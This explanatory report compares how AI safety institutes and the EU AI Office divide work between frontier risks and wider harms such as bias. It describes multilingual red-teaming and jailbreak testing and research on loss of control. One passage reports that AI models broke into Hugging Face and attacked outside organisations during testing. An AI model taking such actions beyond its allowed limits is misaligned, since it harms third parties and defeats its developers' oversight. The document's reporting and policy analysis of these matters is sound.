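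Singapore has tried to address the shortage of safety tests for Asian cultures and languages. In late 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that oversees the institute, ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. About 50 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and some 300 other people took part online. They tried to draw biased answers out of four language models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. Participants wrote prompts in English and their own languages, and human reviewers decided which answers were biased.

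The participants got biased answers about gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality and social class, and most of their successful attempts were in regional languages rather than English. The exercise showed that safeguards tested mainly in English can miss stereotypes that a local speaker would spot at once. It can't show how often ordinary users come across biased answers, because the participants were trying to provoke them. A larger share of successes in Thai or Malay also doesn't prove that a model is worse in those languages unless people tried equally hard in each language.

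The authority has since repeated the exercise, and Japan's institute brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round. Singapore has also become more interested in agents, and a research body there has worked with the South Korean institute on how to evaluate the safety of such systems. The country has paid attention to loss of control too, hosting the meeting of researchers behind the *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025, a list of priorities for AI safety research that includes keeping control of powerful systems after their release.

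### Canada

When Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced C$50 million for a Canadian AI safety institute in April 2024, he said it would help protect the country from the risks of advanced or malicious AI systems, including risks to specific communities. The government launched the institute that November and expected it to work on wider harms, such as dangers from synthetic content, as well as on systems that might escape human oversight.

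Canada's institute has two streams of research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities, runs the first, in which researchers propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal agency, runs the second, which covers government priorities such as cybersecurity and testing with other countries' institutes. This arrangement partly explains the breadth of the Canadian work, because academics who choose their own subjects will choose a wider range than a security ministry would. The government can still direct part of the work towards urgent threats.

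Two projects that CIFAR announced in 2025 show how broad the first stream is. One team is developing tools to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence, such as a faked recording that a judge or a litigant without a lawyer might not recognise. The other studies why language models serve speakers of some dialects worse than others, and how to reduce the difference. Both problems can arise without a frontier model, and a strict reading of the Bletchley agenda would exclude them. They are still safety problems in the Canadian sense, since a forged recording could lead to someone's imprisonment.

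The Canadian institute has also supported research into frontier risks. In July 2025 it joined Britain's institute in announcing the Alignment Project, a fund for research into keeping fast-developing AI under control and in line with human values. Japan's Cabinet Office put the fund at roughly ¥3 billion. Britain had ruled out work on bias only months earlier, but the two institutes could still cooperate on loss of control while disagreeing about bias.

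### A joint test in ten languages

The four institutes' shared interest in language shaped the second of the international network's three joint tests, which examined how to evaluate models across the world's languages. The test took place in the first half of 2025, and the members released their report that summer. Japan's institute has helped to lead the network's joint testing.

Staff tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another language model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked them.

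The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The automatic grader's reliability also varied by language, and it sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A small institute could hardly assess thousands of answers without automatic grading, but a grader that misjudges Telugu or Swahili could make a model look safer than it is. That would be a problem whether an institute is testing for privacy breaches or for help with violent crime.

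## The EU AI Office and the dispute over whether one body should cover both

Like the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, the European AI Office deals with both frontier risks and wider harms, but it also has legal powers over companies.

### A regulator from the start

The European Commission created the AI Office shortly before the AI Act became law. According to its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Office's main purpose was to implement and enforce the Act. Its staff were to develop ways of evaluating general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches, and help national authorities with the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. Besides regulating the industry, the Office was to promote it by speeding up the use of trustworthy AI and supporting economic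 growth.

The Office's powers over companies come from the Act, and only new legislation can change them. In 2025 ministers in London and Washington rewrote their institutes' mandates with a letter and a press statement. Amending the Act in 2026 took about nine months and required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, widened the Office's powers.

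Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as an escalating series. The Office can demand documents, such as a company's own reports on a model's risks. If these are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, allows them to request access to the model, including its source code. Finally, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

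The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Office, which is part of the Commission, investigates, but the Commission makes the formal decision. Developers do not need the Office's approval to release a model.

### A broad definition and a short list

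The AI Act's most important term for frontier models is "systemic risk". Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reproduces the three-part legal definition. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

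This covers many more harms than the Bletchley agenda did, because fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination. But the first condition may exclude much ordinary bias, since the risk is arguably not specific to advanced capabilities if an old, weak model discriminates just as badly as a new one.

The Code is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signatories must always assess four risks:

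- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but it is not one of the four risks in the final version. It is now one of many examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks, along with privacy, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. The Code also names "discriminatory bias" as a tendency that can give rise to systemic risk. But a developer could consider biased hiring, conclude that it does not meet the legal definition of systemic risk, and stop there, which it could not do with biological weapons.

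When enforcement of the AI Act began, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the Code's four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office has not yet shown whether it would act against a developer that neglected bias.

### The first cases

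The Office's first known enforcement work concerns security. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the two companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

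Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If those lawyers are right, the Office could have little power over dangerous tests inside a company, whatever its powers once a model is on the market.

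### A biased hiring tool and a cyberattack

An example helps show how the mandates differ. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a tool built on a frontier model, and the tool places people with names common in one ethnic group below equally qualified people with other names. Suppose the same model can also help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

| Mandate | The biased hiring tool | Who else deals with the bias | Help with the cyberattack |
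|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2023 | Included: the founding paper listed biased outputs as a likely subject of tests | Equality and data protection regulators; employment tribunals | Included |
| UK institute, 2025 | Excluded | The same bodies | Included |
| US institute, 2024 | Probably included, under individual rights | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; courts | Included |
| US institute, 2026 | Excluded | The same bodies | Included, as a named priority |
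| Japan's institute | Included, mainly through guidance and support for government investigations | Government ministries | Included in the 2026 plans |
| EU AI Office | Depends on who made the tool and where it runs | National authorities; courts | Included: signatories of the Code must assess it |

Even where their mandates cover the biased tool, most of these bodies could do little about it. The British institute of 2023 could have tested the underlying model and told the developer or the public what it found, but it could not have stopped the employer from using the tool.

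The European Commission lists software that ranks job candidates for recruiters as an example of high-risk AI, because it could rank people of a certain gender or people with disabilities lower. National authorities will normally enforce the rules for such tools. But under *Article 75* on the European Commission's website, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a small software company built on OpenAI's model. The Office would also supervise a ranking tool inside LinkedIn, one of the designated platforms named in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An outside employer using that tool would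 still answer to its national authority.

The Act's main requirements for hiring tools will not apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mostly on equality and data protection law. When a model helps with a cyberattack, nobody has to work out which authority is responsible, because the Office can already question the model's developer directly.

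### Why a narrow mandate might work better

People who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments do. *AI Safety Institutes* cites the British institute, which opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to such people. If they also work on software used in hiring, they have less time for weapons or loss of control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, similarly told Soares that the EU AI Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models, because it has only about 35 people working on enforcement.

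Secrecy is a further reason for government institutes to specialise in the tests that universities cannot do. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work, a tester needs to know what works, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Testing for hiring bias needs no security clearance, so university researchers can do it, as Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They put different names on real CVs and found that three language models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests.

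A narrow body may also find it easier to win developers' trust. Companies show the British institute confidential information, and *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one reason for the institute to keep some work separate from the AI Office, which is a regulator. A company might well be less open with testers whose findings could support a discrimination lawsuit. Most democracies also already have equality regulators and courts with more experience than computer scientists in deciding what counts as unlawful discrimination.

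### Why a broad mandate might protect more people

Many wider harms are already happening, and some come from the same companies that build frontier models. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. An institute focused only on catastrophes would have had little reason to look for this problem before users found it.

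Divided oversight can also leave a biased hiring tool uncorrected. The authority that supervises an employer may see unfair results without being able to examine the model that produced them, and the model's developer can reply that it never designed the model for hiring. An institute with access to the model could find a fault that affects thousands of employers. The EU has tried to close this gap by letting a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model when it cannot finish investigating a high-risk tool without it. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

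Tests for frontier risks and for wider harms can use the same equipment and methods. In both, testers have to draw out what a model can do, vary their prompts systematically, and check that an automatic grader agrees with people. The international network's test in ten languages used one procedure for privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking. This overlap is a good reason to share software and computers, but a weaker reason to share specialists, since virology and employment law require different expertise.

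An institute limited to security may also put the interests of the state or of industry first. The American centre's work against foreign regulation, for example, does not protect the public from a dangerous model. A duty to look for discrimination would give the institute at least some obligation to people whom neither the military nor AI companies represent. It would not guarantee independence, because a government could still suppress the results.

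In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the British government make its AI safety institute part of a wider regulatory system, in which it would work with sector regulators. The aim was to combine expertise in models with knowledge of how people use them. The safety institute could examine a model while an employment or health regulator examined its use, and both would have legal powers to obtain access to models and block unsafe releases. But this would also bring the safety institute much closer to regulation, which supporters of a small technical body want to avoid.

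### Do other bodies cover what the institutes drop?

The case for a narrow mandate depends heavily on whether anyone else is actually dealing with bias. Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition worth up to £400,000 that the British government launched in 2023 and ran with the equality and data protection regulators. The winning projects covered healthcare, higher education, finance and recruitment. One aimed to reduce bias in CV screening, which is relevant to the hiring example, but a few grants do not replace testing each new frontier model.

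In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and made almost 300 recommendations. But no British body has clearly taken over the institute's former job of testing the underlying models for bias.

In the United States, NIST published guidance on bias in AI in 2022, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. Companies are not required to follow either document. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

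Three months earlier, the president had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice unintentionally disadvantages a group. Biased ranking tools often discriminate in this way. Applicants can still sue, but the federal government was weakening other protections around the time it removed individual rights from the institute's mandate.

The EU has the clearest division of labour on paper, but it is not yet fully working. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026, several member states had still not appointed the national authorities meant to supervise AI systems.

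### Does breadth weaken frontier testing?

By March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. This difference is weak evidence for a narrow mandate, because the British institute had worked under its broad 2023 mandate for almost all of that time and had still tested frontier models. The AI Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, had spent much of its first year organising the drafting of the Code, and would not gain its enforcement powers for another 17 months.

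How well the Office handles frontier risk probably depends more on its staff numbers than on how many harms its mandate covers. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Christoph warns that the Omnibus adds to the strain by making the Office responsible for more AI systems, and that few independent experts can evaluate frontier models. These pressures are the best evidence that a broad mandate could weaken frontier work, because the Office may soon have to assess hiring tools with a staff that is already too small. But its first cases have been about AI agents that hacked outsiders, so its broad legal mandate has not kept it from starting with frontier risk.

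### Does voluntary access shape the tests?

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models may end up studying what developers want it to study. Companies have good reason to welcome tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, since governments hold secret knowledge that companies lack, but they gain less from an official finding that their model discriminates.

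The American centre's published evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 suggest that access influences which models it tests, since all three are open-weight Chinese models that staff could download without asking anyone. However, its mandate also included studying adversaries' systems, which could also explain the choice.

Voluntary access does not explain why Britain dropped bias, either. Once a developer has released a model, testers can check it for bias by sending it thousands of CVs through the service customers use. They need the developer's help mainly to test a model before release or to examine its internals, and such access matters most for finding dangerous abilities early. Legal powers like the AI Office's could therefore help frontier testing at least as much as testing for discrimination.
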